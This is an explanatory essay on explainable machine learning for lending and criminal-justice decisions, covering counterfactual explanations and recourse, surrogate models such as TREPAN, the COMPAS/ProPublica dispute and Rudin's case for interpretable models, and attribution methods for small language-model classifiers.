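A counterfactual describes one specific case, which few people will match exactly. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more. An applicant told to stay longer could stay too long and hurt her chances.

Günther and colleagues give the example of a decision tree trained on American survey data to predict whether people have a high income. The tree predicts a low income for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. With a master's degree and 32 hours a week, the prediction would change to a high income. Working more hours wouldn't change it back, but a doctorate might, because the provider can vouch for the result only if the person's education doesn't go beyond a master's.

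People can also go wrong by changing a feature that the explanation didn't mention. In another example from Barocas and colleagues, a lender considers income and length of employment, but tells a refused applicant only that he should earn more. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise in his current job, both features increase, and a smaller raise than the lender suggested may be enough.

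### From a changed feature to a changed life

The example of the new job shows why we need to separate explanation from recourse. A counterfactual explanation describes a different application that the model would have approved, while recourse requires a person to act in the world, where one change often leads to others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write that people learn from a counterfactual where they need to get to, but not how to get there.

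In their main example, a bank approves a loan if an applicant's salary plus five times her account balance comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. She could make up the difference with a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000, and an ordinary counterfactual would suggest one or the other. But suppose people like her save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 would then add $3,000 to her balance:

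85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000

She needs a raise of $10,000, not $25,000, so the counterfactual asks far too much of her.

Side effects can also cancel out the benefit. Karimi and colleagues describe a team that moves a rice paddy uphill to increase its yield. Higher ground is colder, by about 1°C for every 100 metres, so the move may achieve nothing. The same could happen to the refused applicant. Once she clears her other loan, the money she used for repayments builds up in her account. By the time she reapplies, she has savings and no other loan, and she scores 0.3.

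Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the case it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others. They propose searching instead for the set of actions that takes the least effort, and working out how each action affects every feature before running the model. If clearing the loan leads to savings, this method would replace the advice to clear it with advice that the refused applicant build savings and keep her loan.

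The drawback is that someone has to know how the features affect one another. To calculate the results for one person, Karimi and colleagues assume a complete set of equations for these effects and no hidden common causes. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and even harder to explain to the public. They also point out that counterfactuals can help people check a file for errors without a causal model. If a lender has wrongly recorded a second loan, correcting the record changes nothing else about the applicant, so the ordinary counterfactual is right. Such a counterfactual could have helped OQ, who disputed some of SCHUFA's entries, but it is much less reliable for someone planning her finances for the next two years.

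### When the lender retrains its model

Even good advice takes time to follow, and lenders update their models in the meantime. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) tested whether recommendations from leading methods still hold after a model is updated with corrected data or with data from a different time or place. They found that all three kinds of update could invalidate the recommendations. They also proved a lower bound on the probability of invalidation and showed a trade-off between that probability and the effort the recommended change requires.

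The salary example suggests why advice to make the smallest sufficient change is fragile. A raise of $10,000 brings the applicant to exactly $225,000, so the slightest increase in the requirement would leave her short. Aiming higher would protect her, but she would have to earn or save more. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduces ROAR, a method that searches for changes that will still work after the model shifts, and tests it on lending and education data. Some researchers have found that even retraining on the same data can invalidate earlier recommendations.

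According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who made the recommended change would get the loan, even if the lender had since retrained its model and the new model scored them too low. It seems fair to put this risk on the lender, which controls the retraining. But the lender might have to lend to people it now expects to default, so it would probably put expiry dates on its advice or make the advice more cautious.

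### When many people follow the advice

The advice itself can cause the model to change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer whose model selects software engineers for interviews. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The employer could therefore advise rejected applicants to get a degree or increase their activity. A degree teaches them something, but tools can generate GitHub activity automatically. If many applicants use such tools, activity stops being a sign of skill and the next model may ignore it.

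The numbers for the invented lender show how quickly this can happen. Suppose that each group's score is the share of its members who repay, and that the lender tells all 300 people in the refused applicant's group that savings would get them approved. They borrow money from relatives for a week so that they can show savings, which does nothing for their ability to repay. The lender approves them all and later retrains its model on the results:

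- Of the 50 people who already had savings and another loan, 30 repay.
- Of the 300 newcomers, 120 repay.

That means 150 out of 350 repaid, or 43%. The new model rejects everyone with savings and another loan, including those whose savings are real. 51 newcomers would have been enough to bring the score below 0.5. If the newcomers had really saved, and this had raised their repayment rate to 60%, the score would have stayed at 0.6.

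König and colleagues call recourse *performatively valid* if the retrained model still accepts every case that the original model accepted, regardless of how much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They distinguish features that cause the outcome, such as a degree that makes someone a better engineer, from its effects, such as the GitHub activity of someone who already programs well. Advice to change an effect is risky because it can improve the score without improving the outcome itself.

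More surprisingly, advice to change a cause can also fail. In one of their examples, half of all applicants have a degree. All applicants with a degree are active on GitHub, and 55% of them are qualified. Among applicants without a degree, 45% are qualified, and only the qualified ones are active on GitHub. The employer's model accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it rejects only people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity.

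Suppose all of them get a degree. They were the weakest applicants to begin with, and the degree is enough to qualify only 18% of them. Suppose also that of 100 applications, 80 come from ordinary applicants and 20 from this group. Among the ordinary applicants, 40 have a degree, and 22 of those are qualified. All 20 returning applicants have a degree, but only about 4 are qualified. In total, about 26 of the 60 people with a degree are qualified, or 43%, so the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

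König and colleagues show that advice about causes remains valid if the unobserved influences on the outcome are drawn afresh before the person reapplies. It also remains valid in many common cases where those influences stay the same, for example when they add to the effects of the observed features.

They also ran simulations in five artificial settings and one based on real data about first-year college grades. They compared ordinary counterfactuals, causal recourse of the kind Karimi and colleagues propose, and *improvement-focused* recourse, which recommends only actions likely to make the person qualified. In the college setting, retraining reduced the acceptance rate of people who had followed either of the first two kinds of advice by nearly 80%. The acceptance rate of people who had followed improvement-focused advice didn't change in any of the six settings.

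A bank shouldn't treat that 80% as a forecast, because König and colleagues deliberately made the effect easier to change than the cause, so that the first two methods would always recommend changing the effect, and assumed that every rejected applicant would follow the advice. The results do show that accounting for how features affect one another isn't enough if the only aim is to change the decision. König and colleagues conclude that organisations should recommend only actions that improve a person's qualifications. To do this, a lender would have to know which features cause people to repay, which is harder to establish than which features predict repayment.

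### An explanation card for a refused loan

The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues proposed in 2026 for SHAP also have a version for counterfactuals. It deals with advice that fails close by. They return to the 32-year-old whom the bank advised to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She might plan to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She would then be relying on the first two of these properties, and might believe the third as well:

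- *Monotonicity*: a balance above $14,000 would also get her the loan.
- *Stability of the counterfactual*: the advice still works if her other features change a little, for instance because she is two years older.
- *Stability around the input*: the bank would refuse people similar to her, and the same change would get them approved.

Both kinds of stability involve a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature. A counterfactual is stable if the model approves every case in some box around it. It is stable around the input if the model refuses every case in some box around the applicant but would approve each one after the same change. Günther and colleagues prove that either kind of stability makes a counterfactual informative in their technical sense, but monotonicity alone does not.

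Their example card is for a decision tree trained on German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). The bank tells the applicant that it refused the loan because he has no savings, and suggests that he open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. The rest of the card sets out how far he can rely on this:

- The advice holds for any amount above 100 DM, as long as he doesn't open a checking account.
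- His housing and any other credit make no difference.
- Changes in other features, such as his job or the number of people who depend on him financially, may alter the decision.
- Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, get the same refusal and the same advice.

The condition about the checking account could easily save him from a second refusal. Someone opening a savings account might well open a checking account on the same visit, and an ordinary counterfactual would give him no reason not to.

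The invented lender would have to send the refused applicant two cards, one advising her to build savings provided she keeps her other loan, and one advising her to clear the loan provided she doesn't save. Both would be accurate, but the embarrassment of sending them would give the lender a good reason to fix its model, perhaps with a monotonicity constraint.

For a single decision tree, a card is easy to produce. The tree sorts each application through a series of splits, such as savings above or below 100 DM, and the splits that lead to an approval are the limits of the box. The provider can read these limits off the tree and insert them into a standard text, but it needs a separate search to find the counterfactual.

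Many credit models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, which would make a card harder to produce. The provider can still find a box in which no tree's output changes, but with so many trees it may be tiny. There may be a much larger box in which the trees' outputs change but their total stays above the threshold, though finding it could take a lot of computation. A card can show that the box is tiny, but it can't make the advice any safer. Günther and colleagues made their loan card from a single tree and used a forest of 20 trees only to illustrate how unstable a counterfactual can be.

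Researchers don't yet know how well applicants would understand the cards. Günther and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found counterfactuals that cover a region easier to understand than those that give a single point. They leave for future user studies which conclusions people naturally draw from an explanation and whether a card prevents the wrong ones. A card also describes the current model, so its conditions may no longer hold after the bank retrains the model.

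### Advice or understanding

Many of these criticisms are about what a counterfactual leaves out. Wachter and colleagues reasonably answer that an explanation can help someone act "rather than merely understand". An applicant who needs a loan may have no interest in how the bank's model works. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe a related defence by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who argue that people need reliable knowledge of how to reach their goals to plan their lives, and that recourse provides it.

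Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think that explanations should aim first at understanding. They imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because he is close to retirement. The bank could tell him that it would have approved him if he were five to ten years younger, which explains the refusal but is useless as advice. Or it could tell him that he would have got the loan with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. He might be able to act on that, but he wouldn't learn that his age was the main reason, so he might never think to contest the decision.

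They also object that recourse can shift responsibility onto the wrong person. Suppose a fire spreads through an apartment building because the developer used flammable materials that broke the safety rules. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountains. The tenants could follow this advice in their next apartment, but it would be absurd to offer it as the explanation of why the fire spread.

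In the more realistic law school experiment, two of the five students whose results Wachter and colleagues report were Black. For both, the closest counterfactual raised their exam score and changed their race to white, while none of the white students' counterfactuals changed race. Nobody can act on such a result, but it is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. Recourse methods often rule out changes to features like race and age because people can't make them. With that restriction, the two students would have learned only that they needed better exam scores. Barocas and colleagues warn that such explanations could mislead people into thinking that the decision depended on things under their control.

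This is a strong argument for putting understanding first wherever a decision might be unfair. But the example of the 65-year-old is simpler than many real cases, because Sullivan and Kasirzadeh assume that the closest counterfactual changes the feature that mattered most. The refused applicant has two equally close counterfactuals, and neither shows whether her loan or her lack of savings mattered more. The 65-year-old may also still need the money, and if so, the advice about debt is useful.

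A lender could serve both aims by giving each applicant two counterfactuals, the closest one with no features ruled out and the closest one she could act on. From the second, she learns what she can do to get the loan. If the first changes her age or race, she also learns that she may have grounds to contest the refusal.

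## Distillation into a simpler model

An attribution or a counterfactual describes a single case, so it gives little help to a supervisor who wants to know how a lender treats applicants in general. Distillation is meant to show the general pattern by training a simpler model, called a surrogate, on the original model's outputs.

"Distillation" can also mean compressing several neural networks into one. Hinton and colleagues used the word this way in 2015, according to *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020). The resulting network is smaller but no easier to interpret.

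### Growing a tree from a network's answers

An early program of this kind is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used to turn neural networks into decision trees. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on its own training cases and label each case with the network's answer, ignoring what really happened.
2. Find the yes/no question that best separates the answers. It can be simple ("another loan?") or compound ("at least two of these three?").
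3. Choose the branch where another question could correct the most errors, and repeat.
4. Stop when every branch contains almost only one answer, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

Ordinary tree-building programs have few training cases left near the bottom of a tree. TREPAN can generate more cases that belong on a branch and label them with the network's predictions, so it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. But it draws the value of each feature separately, so some generated cases may combine values that never occur together in real people.

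Craven and Shavlik tested the trees on four tasks, with a limit of 15 questions per tree. They measured accuracy (the share of new cases in which a prediction matched the true outcome) and fidelity (the share in which the tree's prediction matched the network's).

| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree | Accuracy of the TREPAN tree | Fidelity of the TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
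| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees predicted outcomes better than trees trained directly on the outcomes, and they were small, averaging about 9 to 12 questions. But on the promoter task, the tree's prediction differed from the network's in one case out of seven, although the tree was only three points less accurate. A surrogate can therefore predict outcomes well without describing the original model well. Craven and Shavlik also judged how easy a tree is to understand by its size, and did not test whether people understood it.

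### A rule that fits 90% of applicants

For the invented lender, the best first question is whether the applicant has another loan. A tree with only that question approves people without another loan and refuses everyone else. It agrees with the lender on 900 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 90%, but it is wrong for all 100 applicants who have savings.

The refused applicant has another loan and no savings, so this loan-only rule gives the right answer for her. It also implies that savings couldn't help her, which is false. Gaining or losing savings would reverse the lender's decision for every applicant in the table, so the rule is wrong about the effect of savings for all 1,000 people, even though it matches 90% of the decisions. Fidelity misses this error because it measures agreement only on the cases tested, which here were the applicants as they are, not as they would be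 after a change.

Fidelity also depends on how common each kind of case is. If all four rows of the lender's table counted equally, the same rule would have a fidelity of 50%. High fidelity may also be easy to reach. The rule "approve everyone" agrees with this lender 65% of the time. If a lender refused only 2% of applicants, that rule would have a fidelity of 98% without explaining any refusals.

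The supervisor could allow a second question. TREPAN decides where to put it by calculating, for each branch,

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all cases that end up on the branch. The branch for people without another loan has a reach of 0.65 and is right for 600 of its 650 applicants, which gives a priority of 0.05. The other branch has a reach of 0.35 and is right for 300 of 350, which also gives 0.05. The tie means that there are two equally good ways to add a question about savings, and they produce different rules.

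| Surrogate | Fidelity | Wrong for | What it implies about savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loan-only rule*: approve people without another loan | 90% | Everyone with savings | They make no difference |
| *Strict rule*: approve only people with neither savings nor another loan | 95% | People with savings and another loan | They can only hurt |
| *Lenient rule*: refuse only people with another loan and no savings | 95% | People with savings and no other loan | They can only help |
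| *Full tree*: ask about savings on both branches | 100% | Nobody | They help people with another loan and hurt everyone else |

The strict and lenient rules have the same length and fidelity, and both correctly predict the applicant's refusal. One implies that savings would not help her, while the other implies that they would get her the loan. A supervisor cannot choose between the rules from their fidelity figures.

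The full tree makes no errors because it is the lender's own decision rule in another form. That is fine for a model with two features, but a surrogate with perfect fidelity to a credit model that adds up hundreds of trees might be as hard to read as the original, which is why TREPAN needs a size limit.

### The whole model or one neighbourhood

All these rules are *global* surrogates, meant to describe the model on all inputs. A *local* surrogate, such as LIME's weighted linear formula, only has to agree with the model on cases close to the one being explained.

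Suppose the refused applicant's neighbourhood contains every application that differs from hers in at most one feature. The lenient rule agrees with the lender on all of them, so its fidelity as a local surrogate is 100%. It correctly shows that either having savings or clearing her other loan would get her approved. It fails only for people with savings and no other loan, which would include her if she did both. A local surrogate can therefore be better than a global one for advising one person, as long as she knows which changes the neighbourhood covers.

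Local explanations of real models may fit less well. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) cites tests in which the best feature attribution method reached nearly 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often scored lower.

A surrogate can also help find a different explanation, which people read instead of the surrogate. In *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026) look for counterfactuals in planning problems, for example how much larger a district's population would have to be for the best plan to include a health centre there. An exact search takes too long for problems of realistic size, so they approximate the set of changes that would work by using a decision tree, which is much faster to search.

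Errors in the tree matter less in this role if someone checks each result against the original model. If the invented lender searched the loan-only rule for a counterfactual, it would find "clear the other loan", and one run of the original model would confirm it. But the search would never find "build savings", because the rule does not include savings.

### Fidelity for different groups of people

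An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 200 of the lender's 1,000 applicants are over 60, and 80 of them have savings, compared with 20 of the 800 younger applicants. The loan-only rule would still have an overall fidelity of 90%, but it would agree with the lender for 97.5% of the younger applicants and only 60% of the older ones.

Such gaps can arise without any intention to mislead. A program that minimises a surrogate's average error gains more from fitting a large group well than from fitting a small one, and a short rule can rarely fit both well. Popoola and Sheppard's survey of more than 300 publications, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), cites a 2020 study by Begley and colleagues as evidence that explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities. The size of a gap depends on the model, the surrogate and the population,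 so a figure from one study is a poor guide to the gap at another lender. A provider can measure the gap directly by calculating fidelity separately for each group.

People can also build surrogates that deliberately make a model look fair, but one built in good faith can do similar harm if it matches the model much less closely for one group than for another. An older applicant who relies on the loan-only rule is far more likely than a younger one to be misled about the decision on her application.

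### Auditing a model from its past scores

TREPAN can query the network on any input, but an outside auditor may have no access to the model. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) instead starts from a list of past cases, with the score each person received and what happened afterwards. The list may be missing some of the features the model used.

They train two readable models on this list, a *mimic model* that predicts the scores and an *outcome model* that predicts what really happened. Both are additive, with a curve for each feature (and in some versions for pairs of features), so an auditor can compare the two curves for age or number of previous offences. If the mimic model's curve is higher for some age group, that group's risk scores are higher than the outcomes seem to justify.

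Tan and colleagues first tried the method on models they already knew something about. One was a published formula for predicting whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. For another model, the Chicago police had released the scores and 16 features, and had said that the model used only eight of those features. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and practically none to the rest, which included race and sex.

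These results are encouraging, although the New York formula was an easy test because it is additive, like the mimic model. The method worked much less well on the COMPAS reoffending scores, which run from 1 to 10. The mimic models had a typical error of about 2 points, and more flexible models such as random forests did no better.

Tan and colleagues suspected that the data lacked features that COMPAS uses, so they compared the errors of the mimic model and the outcome model. If a missing feature affects both the scores and the outcomes, the two models should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scoring systems. Training on 3,000 more people reduced the typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a lack of cases was probably not the main problem.

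### What ProPublica's model could show about COMPAS

The COMPAS data came from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which reported in 2016 that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Part of its evidence was a statistical model of the scores in Broward County, Florida. After accounting for criminal history, later offences, age and gender, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to be predicted to commit any future crime, and 77% more likely to be rated at higher risk of committing a violent crime. Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

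ProPublica had the scores but not the formula that produced them, so its statistical model was in effect a surrogate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that ProPublica drew conclusions about COMPAS from the features in its surrogate. Most recidivism models use age and criminal history but not race. In her data, race is correlated with both, so a surrogate could predict the scores fairly well with a rule that a person is likely to be arrested "because they are black". That rule would be false about how the original model produced the scores.

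The same thing could happen with the invented lender. If everyone with another loan happened to live north of the river and everyone else lived south of it, the rule "approve people from the south" would have a fidelity of 90%, the same as the loan-only rule, even though the lender's model has no feature for where people live.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to show that COMPAS might not need race. ProPublica had assumed that the effect of age was linear, as the tool's documentation suggested. Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age, because the people with these scores often had no criminal history and their scores should mostly reflect age. If the documentation were right, the lowest scores would fall along a straight line, but they fell by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year from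 then until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

They then subtracted this age curve from the scores and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as a feature. For the general score, a linear model's typical error was 0.562 with race and 0.572 without it. Boosted decision trees performed best, with errors of 0.506 and 0.520. Rudin and colleagues conclude that for each surrogate that used race, they could find one that did not and was almost as accurate. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

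This is a good argument against ProPublica's inference, but it is weak evidence that COMPAS ignores race. Adding race reduced the error in all eight comparisons (four methods for each of two scores), though only by 1.5% to 3%. All the models also left much of the score unexplained, and the data contained none of the answers about work, education or drug use that COMPAS uses. Those answers may be correlated with race. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the tool's designers could check their hypotheses. They also mention a more direct way to deal with competing surrogates. Fisher and colleagues consider all models that approximate COMPAS well and find the ones that depend on race the most and the least. If even the model that depended on race the least relied on it heavily, an auditor would have much stronger evidence that COMPAS depends on race.

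In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica also compared the scores with what defendants did in the next two years. The predictions were correct about equally often for white and Black defendants (59% and 63%), but the errors differed. COMPAS often overestimated the risk for Black defendants, and it mislabelled white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. An auditor can find such differences without a surrogate or knowledge of the formula.

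It may not amount to bias. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by the same measure. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by criminologists, concludes that ProPublica used faulty statistics and failed to show that COMPAS itself is racially biased.

Northpointe's replies show how little outsiders could be sure of about COMPAS. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) report that the company called the equation in its guide for practitioners an informal description of the violence score. They take this as a sign that the formula may transform age, as they had guessed. Researchers had also often said that COMPAS used 137 inputs. The company, by then trading as equivant, called this false in its *Official Response to Science Advances* and said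 that the vast majority of the 137 describe a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues now put the number of inputs to the violence score at no more than 26. They add that they could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and code.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin believes that organisations should not use surrogates to justify keeping an unreadable model for high-stakes decisions. Her argument has the form of a dilemma:

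1. A surrogate either agrees with the original model in every case or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, some of its explanations are wrong. With 90% agreement, one in ten is wrong, and the recipient can't tell whether hers is among them.
3. People who can't tell whether an explanation is right can't rely on it, or on the model it is supposed to explain.
4. If the surrogate does agree in every case, it can do the original's job, and nobody needs the original.

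Either way, there is no good reason to keep the original and explain it with a surrogate.

The second premise needs correcting, because a lender can compare the surrogate's answer with the model's for each applicant and easily avoid giving the loan-only rule to the 100 people whose decisions it gets wrong. But the refused applicant is one of the 900 whose decisions the rule gets right, and it still misleads her about savings. Comparing the answers removes only the errors that Rudin counts, so misleading explanations like this one remain.

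A lender could do better by stating the rule's limits, for instance "we approve people without savings if they have no other loan". This is true of all 900 applicants without savings and makes no claim about anyone else. It is too incomplete to replace the original model, but it is not wrong, so the dilemma applies only to surrogates that claim to cover every case. The applicant would still not learn that savings would help her, but she would no longer have a reason to believe the opposite.

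### What a readable replacement would cost

Few real surrogates are perfect, so the fourth premise matters little in practice if only a perfect surrogate can replace a model. Rudin's broader argument depends on the claim that a readable model can usually be about as accurate as an unreadable one when the features are meaningful facts about a case. She calls it a "myth" that accuracy must be traded off against interpretability.

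Her best-known example is a replacement for COMPAS that a program called CORELS learned from the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on that data are similar to those of COMPAS. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1%. She also found that being able to read the results helped her team correct the data and so make better predictions.

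If each of the invented lender's scores is the true share of the group that repays, it is easy to calculate how much accuracy each simpler rule loses. A decision is right if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't. The original model is right for 785 of the 1,000 applicants, the strict rule for 775, the lenient rule for 765 and the loan-only rule for 755. The lenient rule might be a worthwhile compromise, since it is two percentage points less accurate than the original model but never counts savings against anyone.

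Other evidence is less favourable to Rudin. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, trees trained directly on the outcomes were between 3 and 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks. Tree-building methods have improved since, and Rudin reasonably objects to comparisons between old readable methods and new unreadable ones. The experiments also suggest a use for surrogates that is compatible with her argument. On heart disease, the TREPAN tree closed most of the accuracy gap between the ordinary tree and the network, so a hospital could have used the surrogate instead of the network, and its faithfulness to the network would no longer have mattered.

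Rudin's claim is mainly about data such as age, income and previous offences, and language models are a harder test of it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained so that people can trace its output to parts of the input, to concepts they understand and to training data. The developer, Guide Labs, reports that the model's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similarly sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This suggests that making a language model interpretable may reduce its performance only moderately. However, the figures are the developer's own, and people cannot read a model with 8 billion parameters the way they can read a scorecard.

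Rudin proposes that organisations introducing an unreadable model should have to report how accurate readable alternatives are. This seems a sensible response to uncertainty about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, because it would replace a general argument with a measurement for each model.

### Surrogates for people who cannot replace the model

The dilemma applies to organisations that choose which model to use. ProPublica could not have replaced COMPAS with a simpler model, and neither could a defendant or an academic auditor. Without a surrogate, they may have no information about the model, so the fourth premise gives them no reason to give up surrogates.

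Surrogates can still be inaccurate, but an auditor can use one to decide what to investigate. Tan and colleagues do this by listing several possible causes for each difference between their two models. For example, their mimic model gave COMPAS scores for people over 70 that differed from what would be expected from the outcomes, but only 0.5% of the people in the data were that old. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, to make it clearer that they describe patterns in the scores and not how the model computes them.

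Such a summary is of little use in an individual case. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He found an error in his form, but because the formula was secret, he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. A surrogate with a typical error of 2 points on a 10-point scale could hardly have shown this either. He needed someone to correct the entry and run the real model again.

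### Useful falsehoods in science

Sullivan replies differently to Rudin, arguing that an explanation can be useful even though it is literally false. Scientists often distort things on purpose, which philosophers call idealisation. For example, the ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions have almost no effect on how pressure, volume and temperature are related, so leaving them out helps people see what matters. At high pressure the law fails, and physicists use a different one.

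Sullivan applies an account of idealisation on which a simplification succeeds if it keeps the factors that make a difference and distorts only those that don't. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later removed.

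This standard is more useful than a fidelity percentage because it depends on what the explanation is for. A surrogate that ignored an applicant's middle initial might be a successful idealisation of a credit model. The loan-only rule is more like the Dutch model, since savings make a difference to every applicant. A bank manager could still safely use the rule just to estimate how many of next month's applicants the lender will refuse, as long as the mix of applicants stays the same. It would correctly predict 350 refusals per 1,000, because the 50 savers it wrongly approves and the 50 it wrongly refuses cancel out.

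Sullivan's reply therefore refutes the claim that an explanation is bad simply because it is inaccurate, but it doesn't show that existing methods are good. The philosopher Fleisher argues that feature attributions are idealisations of the same kind as the gas law. Sullivan finds that the leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail by that standard. A provider that wants to defend a surrogate in this way would have to show that what the surrogate leaves out makes no difference to the person receiving the explanation, which would require testing the original model.

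## Decisions made by language models

The invented lender's model takes in two facts about each applicant. A language model can read an applicant's whole letter, so anyone who wants to attribute its decision to features must first decide what the features are. Suppose the refused applicant writes, "I have no savings. I have another loan." If a tester deletes "no", she appears to have savings. Deleting "savings" leaves the incomplete sentence "I have no." Deleting the whole first sentence leaves a letter that doesn't mention savings, which isn't the same as a letter from someone who has some. The model may respond differently to each deletion, even though all three seem to test the importance of savings.

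The way the tester divides the text into features can also change which feature ranks first, even when the Shapley values are calculated correctly. Suppose the words "missed payments" raise the probability of refusal by 0.3, but only if both words are there, and "unemployed" raises it by 0.2. If each word is a feature, the Shapley values are 0.15 for "missed", 0.15 for "payments" and 0.2 for "unemployed", so "unemployed" ranks first. If "missed payments" counts as one feature, it gets 0.3 and ranks first.

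Most language models also write an answer and don't return a score, so there may be no obvious number to divide among the words.

### An audit of small decision models

Some recent language models avoid this last problem. They read a text and a question with fixed options, and return a probability for each option without writing anything. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, in September 2026, and other companies soon followed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audited five such models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Attribution is practical for these models because they are fast. Explaining one decision by running the model on up to 512 altered versions of the text took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster models, compared with 4 to 41 minutes for a model that writes out its answers.

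The audit compared four attribution methods. Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time and records the fall in probability. LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that samples sets of features) delete many combinations of words. S1-SHAP is KernelSHAP applied to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability. When p is close to 0 or 1, a small change in p produces a large change in the log-odds. For example, removing one of two strong reasons might lower p only from 0.989 to 0.943 but the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8.

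The audit's datasets included sentence pairs designed to trick models and messages written to hijack an AI system, but the main comparison of attribution methods used two other datasets. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the triage set, the model reads notes and decides how urgently a patient needs care. Delaunay generated these notes with templates. The scores below are for the smallest model and 100 texts, averaged over removing or keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. As before, high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good.

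| Method | Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI | Sufficiency, e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness, triage | Sufficiency, triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.433 | 0.059 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.464 | −0.022 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.453 | −0.065 |
| S1-SHAP | 0.664 | 0.287 | 0.446 | −0.053 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.056 | 0.393 |

All four methods did much better than a random order, but none was consistently best. The negative sufficiency scores mean that the top-ranked words alone gave a higher probability than the full note. Delaunay attributes this to neutral and distracting sentences diluting the model's certainty. But when Delaunay replaced the removed words with a mask marker instead of deleting them, all three negative scores became positive, so the effect depends at least partly on how the tester removes words. A string of alarming words is also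 unlike any real triage note, yet the model's extra confidence when given one improves the explanation's sufficiency score.

Splitting words into the smaller fragments that the models process changed the scores by no more than 0.03. This suggests that the split has little effect on average faithfulness, although two ways of splitting the text can get similar scores and still rank different words first.

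One of the triage notes describes a woman who has been having a seizure for over five minutes and whose blood pressure is 68/40. KernelSHAP gives "seizing" 0.27 and "emergency" 0.22, far above "clammy" at 0.09. But the word "emergency" appears only in the statement that she arrived at the emergency department. A doctor would find that a poor reason, but the attribution could still be faithful to the model, which classified only 64% of the notes correctly, while the larger models got at least 97% right.

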